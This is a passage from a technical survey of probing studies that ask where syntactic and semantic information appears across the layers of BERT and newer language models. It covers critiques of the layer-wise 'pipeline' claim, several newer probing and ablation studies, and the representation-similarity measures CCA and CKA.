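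Named entities fit the order less well. The paper's abstract puts them between parsing and semantic roles, but BERT-large resolved many examples at layer 1, which gave the task a low expected layer. Predictions for the rest improved slowly through the higher layers, perhaps because they required finer distinctions, such as whether a name refers to a country or an organisation.

The tasks also differed in how widely they were spread across layers. For syntactic tasks, a few layers had most of the mixing weight and most of the gain in score. For proto-roles and relations, the weights were close to uniform and the score kept improving across nearly all 24 layers. Tenney and colleagues did not know whether this was because BERT represents these properties poorly or because semantic information is inherently harder to localise.

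Where BERT does parsing depends on whether the question is about most examples or about the best layer to read, because the score gains came mostly in layers 1 to 7, while the mixing weights were mostly in layers 9 to 20. When the weights had a clear peak, it was usually at or just after the last layer that still improved the score.

### Answers that change on the way up

An average order reveals little about how BERT processes any one sentence, so Tenney and colleagues tracked the probes' predictions through the 12 layers of BERT-base. They chose sentences in which the predictions were uncertain for more than one label, because most labels are uninteresting to follow. Their poster shows the layers at which the predictions changed.

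Tenney and colleagues give the example "he smoked toronto in the playoffs with six hits", from a baseball report. The entity probe first labels "toronto" as a place. By layer 2 or 3, the semantic-role probe labels it as the thing "he" smoked, which here means that he played very well against it. Between layers 3 and 7, the entity label changes to organisation, the correct label for a team. The semantic role is settled before the entity type, the reverse of the classical order.

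In the other example, "china today blacked out a cnn interview", "China Today" is a television network. The probes initially label "today" as a common noun, a date and the time of the event. The part of speech changes to proper noun in layers 3 to 5, and the entity label changes from a date to an organisation in layers 4 and 5. In layers 6 to 9, the role probe starts to shift towards labelling the phrase as the one who blacked out the interview. These corrections follow the classical order, but every probe already gives an answer at the bottom of the network, so no task begins only after another has finished.

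Tenney and colleagues concluded that BERT can use high-level information to correct low-level decisions. Their examples show when the labels changed but not why. Each task has its own probe, and the researchers did not alter the role information to see whether the entity label would change with it. In the baseball sentence, words such as "playoffs" and "hits" could have changed both labels independently.

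### Whole sentences

Jawahar, Sagot and Seddah (2019), in *What does BERT learn about the structure of language?*, described a more clear-cut order, with surface features in BERT's bottom layers, syntax in the middle and semantics at the top. Each of their ten tasks was to predict one property of a whole sentence. For every layer of BERT-base, they trained a probe on only the vector of the special token at the start of the input. The accuracies below are percentages.

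| Task | Group | Layer 1 | Best layer | Accuracy there | Layer 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence length | Surface | 93.9 | 3 | 96.2 | 69.5 |
| Presence of a word | Surface | 24.9 | 4 | 69.8 | 49.1 |
| Depth of the syntax tree | Syntactic | 35.9 | 6 | 41.3 | 34.7 |
| Sequence of top-level phrases | Syntactic | 63.6 | 7 | 84.1 | 76.5 |
| Two neighbouring words swapped | Syntactic | 50.3 | 9 | 87.0 | 86.4 |
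| Tense | Semantic | 82.2 | 9 | 90.0 | 89.5 |
| Subject singular or plural | Semantic | 77.6 | 6 | 88.1 | 84.0 |
| Object singular or plural | Semantic | 76.7 | 7 | 82.2 | 78.7 |
| A noun or verb replaced at random | Semantic | 49.9 | 12 | 65.2 | 65.2 |
| Two joined clauses swapped | Semantic | 53.9 | 9 | 78.7 | 74.9 |

The surface tasks clearly peak at lower layers than the other tasks. By layer 12, sentence length is 21.4 points harder to read than in a BERT with random weights. Jawahar and colleagues suggest that training adds more complex information at the expense of simple features like this one.

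The boundary between syntax and semantics is much less clear. All three syntactic tasks and four of the five semantic ones peak between layers 6 and 9. Niu and colleagues measured agreement with the expected order using Kendall's τ, a rank correlation based on comparing every pair of tasks, which ranges from −1 (complete reversal) through 0 (no relation) to 1 (perfect agreement). It was 0.596 across all ten tasks, but fell to 0.269 without the two surface tasks. Among the 15 pairs of one syntactic and one semantic task, the semantic task peaks at a higher layer in eight, a lower layer in three and the same layer in four.

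Niu and colleagues also tried assigning each task its own layer, choosing the arrangement with the best combined accuracy. The correlation was then 0.455 for all ten tasks and 0.049 without the surface tasks. The correlation can shift this much because many of the peaks are barely higher than the accuracy at nearby layers. Accuracy for tense, for example, stays between 89.7 and 90.0 percent from layer 6 to layer 11, so its highest-scoring layer could easily be an accident of training.

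However, the weak correlation depends on how the tasks are labelled. Niu and colleagues agree with one of their reviewers that tense, subject number and object number are arguably matters of syntax or word form. If these three tasks are counted as syntactic, no semantic task peaks in a lower layer than a syntactic one, and the correlation without the surface tasks rises from 0.269 to about 0.60. Only two semantic tasks then remain, too few to establish a boundary, so the data neither confirm nor refute the order of syntax and semantics.

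Using the special token's vector also complicates the results. At layer 1, this token has had only one attention step to collect information from the rest of the sentence. A probe on its vector detects whether two words have changed places with 50.3 percent accuracy, which is no better than guessing. Part of the improvement at later layers may reflect how long information takes to reach this token. For instance, whether the subject is singular or plural may be easy to read from the subject's own vector much earlier than from the special token's.

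In another experiment, Jawahar and colleagues tested the same grammatical question at different levels of difficulty. They hid a verb and trained probes to predict from its vector whether it was singular or plural. Sentences such as "The keys to the cabinet are on the table" are difficult because a singular noun stands between the plural subject and its verb. Without such a noun, the probe was 90.9 percent accurate at layer 1 and 95.7 percent at layer 8. With one, it was 40.4 percent accurate at layer 1 and 75.7 percent at layer 8. With three or four, it was most accurate at layer 9.

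These sentences all involve the same linguistic level, but the harder ones depend much more on the upper layers. A task could therefore appear late in BERT because its examples are difficult or involve distant words, whether or not it is semantic.

### One task across many layers

De Vries and colleagues tested whether the pipeline order holds outside English. They compared BERTje, a Dutch BERT, with a multilingual BERT trained on 104 languages, both with 12 layers. Both models roughly followed the pipeline order on Dutch data for part of speech, dependencies, named entities and coreference.

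The mixing weights for every task peaked at an earlier layer in the multilingual model than in BERTje. De Vries and colleagues suggest that a model with a large vocabulary and many languages may have to start converting its representations back into particular tokens sooner. On most tasks, BERTje's probes also gave more weight to layer 0 than the multilingual model's did. Languages share word pieces in the multilingual model, so a piece on its own is more ambiguous.

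They then looked at part of speech more closely. Of 11,581 words in one test set, all 26 probes (one for each layer of each model, including layer 0) gave the correct answer for about 85 percent. Among the other 1,720 words, closed classes, such as determiners and pronouns, generally became easier to recognise over the first six layers and then stayed about the same. Verbs kept getting easier for longer than nouns did. Adjectives and adverbs became harder to recognise in the later layers, and the probes confused nouns with adjectives more often in the upper half of each model.

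Reporting a single peak layer for part of speech hides the fact that some of the probes' answers went from right to wrong and back again across layers. In a sentence about "the free but responsible" person, BERTje's probes mistook the Dutch word for "but" for an adverb at layers 4, 5 and 10, and the multilingual model's probes did so at layers 3 to 7. BERTje's probes mislabelled "Duitstalig" ("German-speaking") as a proper noun at layers 4, 5, 7, 8 and 9 but labelled it correctly at lower and higher layers. This mistake is understandable because the word is closely tied to a country's name. De Vries and colleagues suggest that the middle layers may group such words by properties other than part of speech.

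*Analyzing Individual Neurons in Pre-trained Language Models* (2020) supports the view that information in BERT is widely spread across layers. For each linguistic task, the study selected the most useful individual entries from the vectors of all layers. These came from every layer in BERT but from fewer layers in the other models.

A probe's best layer may also be far above the layer where the information first becomes available. In *Where Does Linguistic Information Emerge in Neural Language Models?*, Kunz and Kuhlmann (2022) measured how much a probe improves when it receives a layer's vector in addition to the previous layer's. They tested 12-layer BERT models for seven languages. In one comparison, they looked at words used as their most frequent part of speech and words used as a less frequent one. The less frequent uses should require more context, so information about them should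 appear in later layers.

In the English model, plain accuracy peaked at layer 4 for the common uses and layer 7 for the uncommon ones, as the pipeline would suggest. But the largest improvement over the previous layer came at layer 1 for both. Averaged over the seven languages, the largest gain came earlier for the uncommon uses (layer 1.3) than for the common ones (layer 2.1), and the first three layers accounted for about 76 percent of the total gain in both. Only the other comparison supported the expected order: a word's head (the word it depends on) emerged before the head of that head. Neither pattern was consistent across the languages.

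### Depth or dispersion

Tenney and colleagues inferred the pipeline order from their charts without testing it statistically. Niu and colleagues tested it by putting the tasks in the order of the table at the start of this section, with proto-roles and relations last, and calculating how strongly several measures from BERT-large correlated with this order.

| Measure | Correlation with the pipeline order | p-value |
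|---|---|---|
| Centre of gravity | 0.319 | 0.44 |
| Expected layer | 0.933 | 0.0005 |
| Concentration of gains in a few layers | −0.869 | 0.005 |
| Tendency of gains to shrink with depth | −0.793 | 0.02 |

The order of the tasks is not statistically distinguishable from chance when measured by centre of gravity. The correlation is very strong when measured by expected layer, but Niu and colleagues doubt that it has much to do with depth. The largest gain for every task occurs in the first four layers, and for six of the eight tasks it occurs in the first layer.

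A high expected layer can arise simply because gains are spread out. Suppose that one task makes its entire gain at layer 1, so its expected layer is 1. Another makes half its gain at layer 1 and the other half evenly across all 24 layers. Its expected layer is

$$0.5\cdot 1+0.5\cdot 12.5=6.75$$

The second task appears almost six layers higher, although both tasks improve most at the same layer and nothing notable happens around layer 7. The negative correlation for concentration shows that gains are more evenly spread for tasks later in the pipeline order. This could produce much of the rise in expected layer.

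Niu and colleagues also object to averaging layer numbers, because the numbers give the order of the layers but not the distance between them. This objection seems less serious, since a layer number does count the blocks that a vector has passed through. To avoid averaging, they ranked the 24 layers by gain and compared this ranking with the layers' actual order. A score of 1 would mean that gains shrink steadily from the bottom layer to the top, and a negative score would mean that they tend to grow. The scores ranged from 0.659 for part of speech to 0.261 for relations, so the early layers tended to contribute more even for the most semantic tasks.

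These scores (the last row of the table) also fall from earlier to later tasks in the pipeline, but slightly less consistently than the concentration of gains. Niu and colleagues conclude that the evidence fits another account equally well, in which BERT holds surface, syntactic and semantic information in parallel stripes that run through all its layers, with the semantic information more evenly dispersed. On this account, later tasks have a higher expected layer because BERT processes them throughout the network, rather than only after earlier tasks are finished.

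With only eight tasks, correlations of −0.869 and −0.793 are too similar to show whether dispersion or depth is the better explanation. The result for centre of gravity is weak partly because proto-roles and relations come last in the order used for the test but have nearly uniform mixing weights, which put their centres close to layer 12. Most of the weight for other tasks lies in layers 9 to 20, so their centres can easily be higher. Proto-roles and relations would therefore weaken the correlation even if the other six tasks were in perfect order.

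Coreference is a better test because it has a definite place at the end of the classical pipeline. Niu and colleagues group it with proto-roles and relations as a task that cannot be localised. Tenney and colleagues partly disagree, since they contrast BERT with ELMo, whose mixing weights for coreference are only weakly concentrated. If BERT's weights for coreference do peak clearly, and in a higher layer than those for syntax, dispersion alone cannot explain the difference.

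In *Not All Models Localize Linguistic Knowledge in the Same Place*, Fayyaz, Aghazadeh and colleagues (2021) used code length instead of mixing weights, because differences in vector length can make mixing weights misleading. They found that linguistic knowledge was in deeper layers in ELECTRA than in BERT, and in shallower layers in XLNet. Both models are related to BERT but have different training objectives.

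### Layer weights for each sentence

Scalar mixing learns one set of layer weights for a whole task, so it can't show whether different sentences rely on different layers. To find out, Niu and colleagues designed GridLoc, a probe that gives each sentence its own token and layer weights.

At each layer $l$, a small recurrent network reads the token vectors $h_t^{(l)}$ and gives every token a weight $a_t^{(l)}$. The weights sum to one, and the weighted average of the token vectors becomes a summary of the layer. GridLoc then gives each summary a weight $b_l$, averages the summaries, and passes the result to a classifier:

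$$\hat h^{(l)}=\sum_t a_t^{(l)}h_t^{(l)},\qquad \tilde h=\sum_l b_l\,\hat h^{(l)}$$

The layer weights $b_l$ depend on the summaries, so they can differ between sentences. Niu and colleagues applied GridLoc to the ten sentence-level tasks in BERT-base. They trained it from 20 random starting points for 30 rounds each and recorded which layer received the most weight after every round, which gave 600 results per task.

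The rank correlation with the order of surface, syntactic and semantic tasks was 0.503, and 0.134 without the surface tasks. As in the earlier re-analysis, surface tasks relied on lower layers, while syntactic and semantic tasks overlapped in the middle and upper layers.

The 600 results make the estimate for each task more stable, but they add no new tasks and do not correct the questionable labels for tense and number. Some also come from early rounds of training. In one run that Niu and colleagues illustrate, the layer weights did not settle until about round 15, so some of the 600 results probably add noise and weaken the correlation.

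The preferred layer varied between sentences, with a standard deviation ranging from about 0.6 layers for tree depth to 2.4 for tense. The standard deviation also depended on the starting point. For detecting swapped words, it was 2.16 layers in one run and 0.78 in another. A single layer number for a task therefore does not capture this variation, which comes partly from BERT and partly from the probe.

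The token weights were much more stable. On nine of the ten tasks, GridLoc usually gave the most weight to the same token at every layer, and that token made linguistic sense. For tense it was the verb or a piece of it such as "-ed", and for swapped clauses it was the conjunction. The weights show which tokens contain the information needed for each task, though someone who knew the tasks could have predicted many of these tokens without looking inside BERT.

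Tree depth was the exception. Prepositions received the most weight at layer 3.2 on average, verbs at 5.0 and nouns at 7.3. Niu and colleagues take this as evidence against the pipeline, because parts of speech belong to the same linguistic level but receive the most weight at different layers. The pattern shows that different kinds of words were useful to the probe at different layers, but it doesn't show that BERT identifies prepositions before nouns.

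### How much of the claim survives

In the original paper, Tenney and colleagues made a more limited claim than the title suggests. They called the work exploratory, studied only BERT closely, and said the order holds on average but often not in individual sentences. They also warned that finding a pattern with a probe does not show how the model uses it. Much of the later criticism applies to a stricter version of the claim, in which each layer performs one task and passes the finished result to the next.

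That strict version is wrong, because probes can extract answers for many tasks from the first layers on, and those answers can change in any order. The evidence also doesn't support a sharp division into syntactic middle layers and semantic top layers, since probe performance on most of Jawahar and colleagues' semantic tasks peaks in the same layers as on their syntactic ones.

Most of the evidence fits the weaker claim that properties that depend on a single word or its immediate surroundings usually become easy to read at lower layers than properties that depend on distant words. Part of speech becomes easy to read at lower layers than coreference in the networks that Peters and colleagues tested, in BERT-large and, roughly, in the two models that de Vries and colleagues tested. The experiment on verb agreement shows a similar effect within a single grammatical task. This claim may describe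 the order better than "syntax before semantics" because it does not depend on disputed labels and it explains why easy examples of late tasks are often solved early.

Within syntax, too, small structures seem to come before large ones. In *Derivational Probing*, Someya, Yoshida and colleagues (2025) applied the structural probe to weighted mixtures of BERT's layers and calculated an expected layer for different parts of the syntax tree. In all four types of simple sentence they tested, and in both sizes of BERT, the links inside phrases such as "a major stir" had a lower expected layer than the links between the main verb and its direct dependents, such as its subject. This comparison is fairer than one between part of speech and coreference, because the same probe scores both kinds of link in the same trees. It still relies on expected layer, so the links around the main verb could rank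 higher partly because their gains are more spread out across layers.

Both sides also agree that information about proto-roles and relations is spread across more layers than information about syntax. This spread is the main feature of the parallel account, and Tenney and colleagues had already found it. The two accounts are compatible if all kinds of processing start in early layers but those that need more context continue through more layers.

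None of these experiments shows that BERT is a pipeline, in which later tasks depend on the results of earlier ones rather than just following them. Testing this would require removing information about, say, part of speech at a low layer and checking whether parsing or coreference fails at higher layers. The closest evidence comes from Elazar and colleagues, who removed part-of-speech information from earlier layers and found that later layers largely recovered it. In a strict pipeline, a later stage could not recover a missing earlier result. BERT's later layers can because they infer part of speech from the other information still in the residual stream.

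## Linguistic structure across the layers of newer language models

The evidence for a pipeline comes mostly from BERT, which has at most 340 million parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). Newer models can have hundreds of billions, and most of them use only the preceding context. Many have also had instruction tuning, further training that teaches them to follow requests. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (Li and Subramani, 2025) probed 25 models, from BERT-base to Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, to find out whether BERT's patterns also appear in newer models.

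Different versions of this work make different claims. An October 2025 preprint titled *Echoes of BERT* reported a pipeline-like order over eight tasks, similar to the one Tenney and colleagues found in BERT. The abstract of the ACL conference version, *Model Internal Sleuthing* (Li and Subramani, 2026), covers only two properties of single words, their dictionary form and their inflection. The narrower abstract doesn't retract the eight-task result, but the claim of a pipeline in newer models comes from the October preprint. The figures below come from the August 2025 version, which also covers only those two properties.

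### Dictionary form and inflection

"Walk" and "walked" share a dictionary form, or lemma, while "walked" and "jumped" share an inflection. Li and Subramani trained two probes for every layer, one to predict a word's lemma and the other its inflection, using annotated text in English, Chinese, German, French, Russian and Turkish. The English data contained 7,848 lemmas and eight inflection classes, such as plural, past and superlative.

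A linear probe identified the lemma with 80 to 100 percent accuracy in the lowest layers, and accuracy then fell with depth. Among the English results, it fell most steeply in DeBERTa-v3-Large, a relative of BERT, from about 90 to 30 percent. In Turkish it fell from 95 to 25 percent, whereas Russian models still reached 60 to 80 percent. The probe's accuracy for inflection stayed at 90 to 100 percent across all layers in nearly all models, and at 85 to 92 percent in Turkish.

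This contrast arises partly because choosing among eight classes, one of which covers 36 percent of the English words, is much easier than choosing among thousands of lemmas, many of them rare. Probes also do much worse on some inflections than others, which the flat curve for inflection does not show. In the instruction-tuned Qwen2.5-1.5B, linear probes averaged 96.5 percent across layers on singular forms but only 63.0 percent on superlatives, which make up 0.5 percent of the data.

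A probe can often recognise inflection from the word itself, for instance from the ending "-ed". Li and Subramani did not separately examine forms that are ambiguous without context, such as "walk", which can be an infinitive or a present-tense verb. Their result therefore shows that inflection remains readable in the models' representations, but gives little evidence about when the models infer it from context.

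They also trained a small neural network with 64 hidden units to look for information that a linear probe can't detect. For inflection, the network scored 1 to 5 points higher than the linear probe in some multilingual and single-language models and no higher in Qwen2.5, so a linear probe was enough.

The August 2025 version gives contradictory results for lemmas. In its main results, the network outperforms the linear probe in every language, and Li and Subramani conclude that lemma information becomes increasingly non-linear with depth. But in their later analysis, the linear probe is ahead by 20 to 50 points, with the largest lead in the early layers. The network's results are doubtful in any case, because its 64 hidden units may be too few to distinguish thousands of lemmas. In the abstract of the 2026 version, they write only that lexical identity weakens with depth, which the linear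 results support.

A control task with random labels gave a selectivity of 0.4 to 0.6 for inflection and almost zero for lemmas. The lemma result follows largely from the task, because a word's random label and its lemma both depend on which word it is, so a probe that can identify the word can learn either one. Li and Subramani instead interpret the lemma result as memorisation.

In the middle layers, probes recovered a word's lemma from the output of the attention steps only 20 to 40 percent of the time, compared with 60 to 90 percent from the residual stream. They could still recover inflection from both. Perhaps the residual stream carries a word's identity up from the embedding, while attention mostly adds information about its context.

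Li and Subramani also tried to change inflection inside the models. For each inflection class $i$, they calculated a steering vector, which pushes a representation towards that class:

$$s_i=\mu_i-\lambda\,\frac{1}{|C|-1}\sum_{j\in C,\,j\ne i}\mu_j$$

Here $\mu_i$ is the average vector for words in class $i$, $C$ is the set of classes, and $\lambda$ sets how strongly to subtract the other classes. In most models, adding these vectors to the representations of 1,000 test words changed a probe's probability for an inflection class by more than 0.95 at every layer. In Qwen2.5, the change dipped to between 0.6 and 0.7 about a tenth of the way through the layers.

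The 2026 abstract links weaker steering to middle layers that compress their representations into very few dimensions, though probes still identify inflection accurately there. Compression can't be the whole explanation, because in the 2025 figures the middle layers of GPT-2 and Pythia-6.9B are as compressed as those of Qwen2.5, but Li and Subramani note a dip only in Qwen2.5.

The steering experiment measured a probe's answer instead of the model's output, so it doesn't show that the models use inflection. *Steering Language Models in Multi-Token Generation* (2025) provides better evidence. It describes separate directions for tense and aspect (for example, whether an action is ongoing or complete). Adding these directions at every generated token changed the grammar of the resulting text. How well this worked depended on the model, the task and the length of the added vectors.

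### Syntax and meaning in DeepSeek-V3

Whole sentences allow a more direct comparison of syntax and meaning. In *Differential syntactic and semantic encoding in LLMs*, Acevedo, Laio and Baroni (2026) studied DeepSeek-V3, a left-to-right model with 671 billion parameters. They assembled about 2,000 pairs of short sentences with the same sequence of parts of speech but unrelated meanings, such as "The weary traveler stopped at an inn" and "A clever fox hid behind a bush". They also paired each original sentence with a paraphrase.

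To compare the originals with their partners at a given layer, they checked whether the two sets had the same neighbours. If the traveler sentence is closest to some other original, the fox sentence should be close to that original's partner. With $N$ pairs, and $r^A_{ij}$ as the rank of sentence $j$ among the neighbours of sentence $i$ in set $A$, the score is

$$\text{similarity}=1-\frac{1}{N^2}\left(\sum_{i,j:\,r^A_{ij}=1}r^B_{ij}+\sum_{i,j:\,r^B_{ij}=1}r^A_{ij}\right)$$

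It is 0 when the two arrangements are unrelated and about 1 when the nearest neighbours always match.

Acevedo and colleagues joined the vectors of the last six tokens end to end and found that similarity between sentences with the same syntax was above 0.7 at every layer. When they averaged the token vectors instead, which discards word order, similarity was lower but still above 0.4. Similarity between paraphrases was low in the early layers, high in the central ones, and dropped clearly only at the last layer. In the much smaller Gemma 3 12B, similarity between paraphrases peaked earlier and then dipped.

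Syntax therefore stays recognisable from the bottom of the network to the top, while shared meaning becomes recognisable later. Acevedo and colleagues see this as partial support for a pipeline.

The materials favour that order, however. A sequence of parts of speech is often easy to work out from the words and their positions, which the input already contains. Paraphrases differ in wording and often in word order, so the bottom layers have little shared input to match. Acevedo and colleagues also point out that sentences with the same sequence of parts of speech can differ in structure. In "I ate the mango with a spoon", the final phrase modifies "ate", but in "I liked the twist in the plot", it modifies "twist". Their measure can't show at which layer a model makes this distinction.

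They next tried to separate the two kinds of information. Averaging the vectors of many sentences with the same parts of speech should cancel their meanings and leave their syntax. Averaging the vectors of a sentence's translations into six languages should leave mostly its meaning. To remove either component from a sentence vector $x$, they subtracted the part of $x$ that points along the average $c$:

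$$x'=x-\frac{x\cdot c}{\lVert c\rVert^2}\,c$$

They then tested whether a linear probe could identify the sequence of parts of speech, and whether the right paraphrase was among the three closest to the sentence. The percentages below are for the best layer in each case.

| Component removed | Parts of speech identified | Paraphrase in top three |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85 | 85 |
| Meaning | 85 | 66 |
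| Syntax | 10 | 90 |
| Meaning of a random sentence | 85 | 83 |
| Syntax of a random sentence | 81 | 85 |

The first column is strong evidence that a simple linear operation can remove the sequence of parts of speech. Meaning is harder to remove, since the correct paraphrase still ranked in the top three about two thirds of the time. Together, the two averages explained at most about 40 percent of a sentence vector's squared length in the central layers.

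Acevedo and colleagues also argue that syntax depends less on meaning than meaning does on syntax. On their similarity score, removing meaning barely changed the similarity of sentences with the same syntax, but removing syntax made paraphrases less similar. In the table, however, removing syntax made paraphrases slightly easier to find. The asymmetry may therefore depend on whether the measure is based on a sentence's general neighbourhood or only its best match.

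These experiments test which layers contain linguistic information and, to a lesser extent, the order in which different kinds of it appear across the layers. None of them changes the vectors while DeepSeek-V3 is generating text, so they don't test whether the model uses this information.

### Function words and vector length

Gerald Penn, who co-authored Niu and colleagues' critique of the pipeline claim, has since reported evidence for a similar order without using probes. In *Some Tokens Behave like Magnets*, Liu, Srinivasan and Penn (2026) examined the lengths of token vectors as well as their directions.

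For each token in a text, they measured the cosine between its vector and every other token's vector, then fitted a straight line to predict the other vectors' lengths from these cosines. If the line fits well, they call the token a magnet. Vectors that point in a similar direction to the magnet's vector tend to be short if the magnet is repelling and long if it is attracting. The strength of a magnet is the share of the variation in length that the line explains. This is a correlation, so a strong magnet need not have caused the other vectors' lengths.

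Liu and colleagues applied the method to BERT, GPT-2, Qwen2.5-3B, Gemma 3 1B and Llama 3.2 3B, using 100 paragraphs. They gave the left-to-right models each paragraph twice and analyzed only the second copy, where every token could attend to the full text in the first copy.

In the early layers of all five models, function words such as "the" and "was" tended to be repelling magnets. The correlation between a token's magnet score and whether it was a content word reached 0.8, then declined with depth. Many magnets changed polarity in the middle layers, and in BERT most were attracting by the late layers.

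The fading link with function words is not in itself evidence of semantic processing, although it looks like a shift from grammar to content. Function words are also among the most frequent words, so frequency could account for part of the early pattern. The result doesn't conflict with the stable syntactic similarity in DeepSeek-V3, because a layer can preserve information about parts of speech even when parts of speech no longer affect the relation between length and direction.

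The stronger evidence comes from an ablation experiment in which Liu and colleagues fine-tuned BERT separately for part-of-speech tagging, sentiment analysis and question answering, then replaced the vectors of strong magnets with zeros. Removing repelling magnets from early layers reduced tagging accuracy from 91 percent to below 10 percent but left performance on the semantic task largely intact. Removing attracting magnets from late layers had the opposite effect.

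Together, the two results are evidence that fine-tuned BERT uses early and late layers differently. Tagging requires an answer for every token, while sentiment analysis requires only one for the whole text, so zeroing many token vectors should damage tagging more. That could explain the early result, but not easily the late one, in which the removals damaged sentiment analysis more. Liu and colleagues tested only the correlations on the four newer models, so the results don't establish that those models also use early and late layers differently.

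Fine-tuning also changes the magnets' polarity. In the model trained to find answers within a passage, the answer's tokens became repelling magnets in the last layer, while most other tokens were attracting. Polarity there seems to reflect more what the model has to output than whether a word is grammatical or lexical.

### Components shared by different kinds of agreement

Syntax may also depend on a small part of each layer. In *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units*, Kryvosheieva, de Varda and colleagues (2025) looked for individual entries in the residual stream, or "units", that respond differently to grammatical and ungrammatical sentences. They tested seven models with 1.5 to 7.2 billion parameters on 67 grammatical phenomena, using 1,000 sentence pairs for each phenomenon.

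For each phenomenon, they selected the 1 percent of units with the most reliable difference from the outputs of all layers combined. In GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers and 1,600 entries per vector, this was 768 units. When they repeated the selection on two separate halves of the sentence pairs, 63 to 95 percent of the units were the same. When they randomly labelled grammatical sentences as grammatical or ungrammatical, the overlap was about 1 percent.

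Subject-verb agreement, determiner-noun agreement ("this book", "these books"), and agreement between words such as "herself" and their antecedents shared many units. The average overlap between one kind of agreement and the others was 15 to 23 percent, compared with 6 to 8 percent between agreement and other phenomena. Different kinds of agreement also shared units in Russian and Chinese. Across 57 languages, those with more similar grammar shared more units for subject-verb agreement.

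There was no general syntax module. No unit was selected for all 67 phenomena, and phenomena that linguists group together, such as those involving quantifiers or those involving irregular word forms, sometimes had almost no units in common.

Kryvosheieva and colleagues then set the selected units to zero and tested the models on sentence pairs they had not used for the selection. Accuracy in preferring the grammatical sentence fell by an average of 7.6 points, compared with 1.7 points for random units. The drop varied widely between models, from 20.9 points in Gemma 3 4B and 12.7 in Mistral 7B to only 0.8 in a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model. The evidence that models use the selected units is therefore strong for some models and weak for others.

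This study defines location as which entries respond, pooled across all layers, so the overlap figures can't show whether a model processes agreement before or after anything else. Each layer also adds to the same residual stream, so an entry that responds at one layer may still respond at the next. Some of the selected units could therefore be a single signal counted at several layers.

### Readable structure that doesn't reach the answer

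In "John told Mary to leave", Mary is the one who would leave, but in "John promised Mary to leave", John is. A model that always picks the nearest preceding noun gets the first sentence right and the second wrong. *Encoded but Not Decoded* (Lu, Wang and Huang, 2026) uses such sentences to test whether models fail because they don't represent the structure or because they don't use it.

They wrote 48 items in English, Chinese and German, half of each type, and measured the same choice between two nouns in three ways. They measured behaviour by comparing the probabilities the model gave to the two answers in a question-answering task and a paraphrase task. They measured readout by applying the model's own output step to each layer's vectors. They also trained a linear probe. The table gives the percentage of correct choices, averaged over the two tasks for behaviour and taken from the best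 layer for each of the other measures.

| Model | Behaviour | Readout | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 59.4 | 70.8 | 93.8 |
| Qwen3-0.6B, instruction-tuned | 51.0 | 66.7 | 83.3 |
| Qwen3-14B, instruction-tuned | 79.2 | 79.2 | 100.0 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 57.3 | 68.8 | 81.2 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, instruction-tuned | 51.0 | 58.3 | 62.5 |
| Gemma-4 E4B | 56.2 | 60.4 | 60.4 |
| Gemma-4 E4B, instruction-tuned | 46.9 | 58.3 | 66.7 |

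The order of the columns partly results from the method. The readout score is the best over all layers, and the probe score is the best over all layers and several combinations of token vectors, but the behaviour score involves no such selection. With 48 items, scores from random guessing have a standard deviation of about 7 points, so the best of many probes could reach the 60s by chance. The two Gemma models and the instruction-tuned Llama therefore provide little evidence of hidden knowledge, but Qwen3's scores are much too high to be explained this way.

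The gap is clearest in sentences like the one with "promised". On these, the instruction-tuned Qwen3-0.6B answered only 25 percent of the questions correctly, while a probe reached 90.3 percent. The model's score was well below chance, which suggests that it usually chose the nearest noun. With Qwen3-14B, the gap nearly disappeared on sentences like the one with "told", where the model scored 95.8 percent in the paraphrase task and the probe scored 100 percent. On sentences like the one with "promised", the model scored only 58.3 percent in the same task, while the probe again scored 100 percent.

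A probe could reach such a score without finding a representation of who leaves, because the main verb determines the answer. The vectors would only need to contain the verb, and the probe could learn which noun goes with it. The model would then have the necessary information but might never have combined it into an answer.

In an ablation experiment, Kryvosheieva and colleagues found that removing syntax-responsive units impaired grammatical judgements. Their experiment tested a different use of syntax, so their finding doesn't necessarily conflict with this result. A model can use grammatical information to choose between "donate" and "donates" but still pick the nearest noun when asked who is supposed to leave.

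Lu and colleagues conclude that instruction tuning harms behaviour more than it harms the underlying representation. Their figures support this for Qwen3-0.6B, where behaviour fell by 14 percent of its original value and probe accuracy by 11 percent. In Llama-3.2-1B, however, behaviour fell by 11 percent and probe accuracy by 23 percent.

They also used activation patching, which copies vectors from one run into another to see which layers affect the answer. In instruction-tuned models, the layer they identified through the output step was about ten layers later than the one they identified with a probe. They call this evidence preliminary. If it holds up, the layer where a probe reads syntax best can be far below the layer where the model uses it to produce an answer.

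## Comparing layers, and how the training objective shapes them

A probe reveals only the property it was trained to predict. To measure how much representations change overall between two layers, researchers pass the same inputs through a model, save the vectors at both layers, and calculate how similarly the layers arrange those inputs. The same comparison works for two models, or for one model before and after further training.

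The vectors from one layer form a matrix $X$, with a row for each of $n$ inputs and a column for each of the $p$ entries in a vector. A second matrix $Y$ holds another layer's vectors for the same inputs. Comparing $X$ and $Y$ entry by entry makes little sense across models, because two training runs can store the same information in different entries. A similarity measure therefore has to ignore some differences, and the result can depend on which ones it ignores.

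### Canonical correlation, CKA and RSA

Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) looks for a weighted sum of the columns of $X$ and a weighted sum of the columns of $Y$ that correlate as strongly as possible across the inputs. It then looks for further pairs of sums, each uncorrelated with the earlier ones:

$$\rho_i=\max_{a_i,b_i}\mathrm{corr}(Xa_i,\,Yb_i)$$

The usual score is the average of the $\rho_i$. Since the weights can take any values, CCA ignores every invertible linear transformation, including one that stretches some directions and shrinks others. A direction in which the inputs hardly vary therefore counts as much as the one in which they vary most. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019) proved in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* that no measure that ignores all such transformations can distinguish one full-rank representation from another if the vectors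 have at least as many entries as there are inputs.

Projection-weighted CCA (PWCCA) gives more weight to the sums that account for more of the first layer:

$$\mathrm{PWCCA}=\frac{\sum_i\alpha_i\rho_i}{\sum_i\alpha_i},\qquad \alpha_i=\sum_j|\langle Xa_i,\,x_j\rangle|$$

where $x_j$ is the $j$-th column of $X$. The weights come from $X$ alone, so swapping the two layers can change the score.

Centred kernel alignment (CKA) starts from the dot products between inputs. Two layers get a high score if the pairs of inputs with large dot products in one also have large dot products in the other. Once every column has an average of zero, the linear version is

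$$\mathrm{CKA}(X,Y)=\frac{\lVert Y^{\top}X\rVert_F^2}{\lVert X^{\top}X\rVert_F\,\lVert Y^{\top}Y\rVert_F}$$

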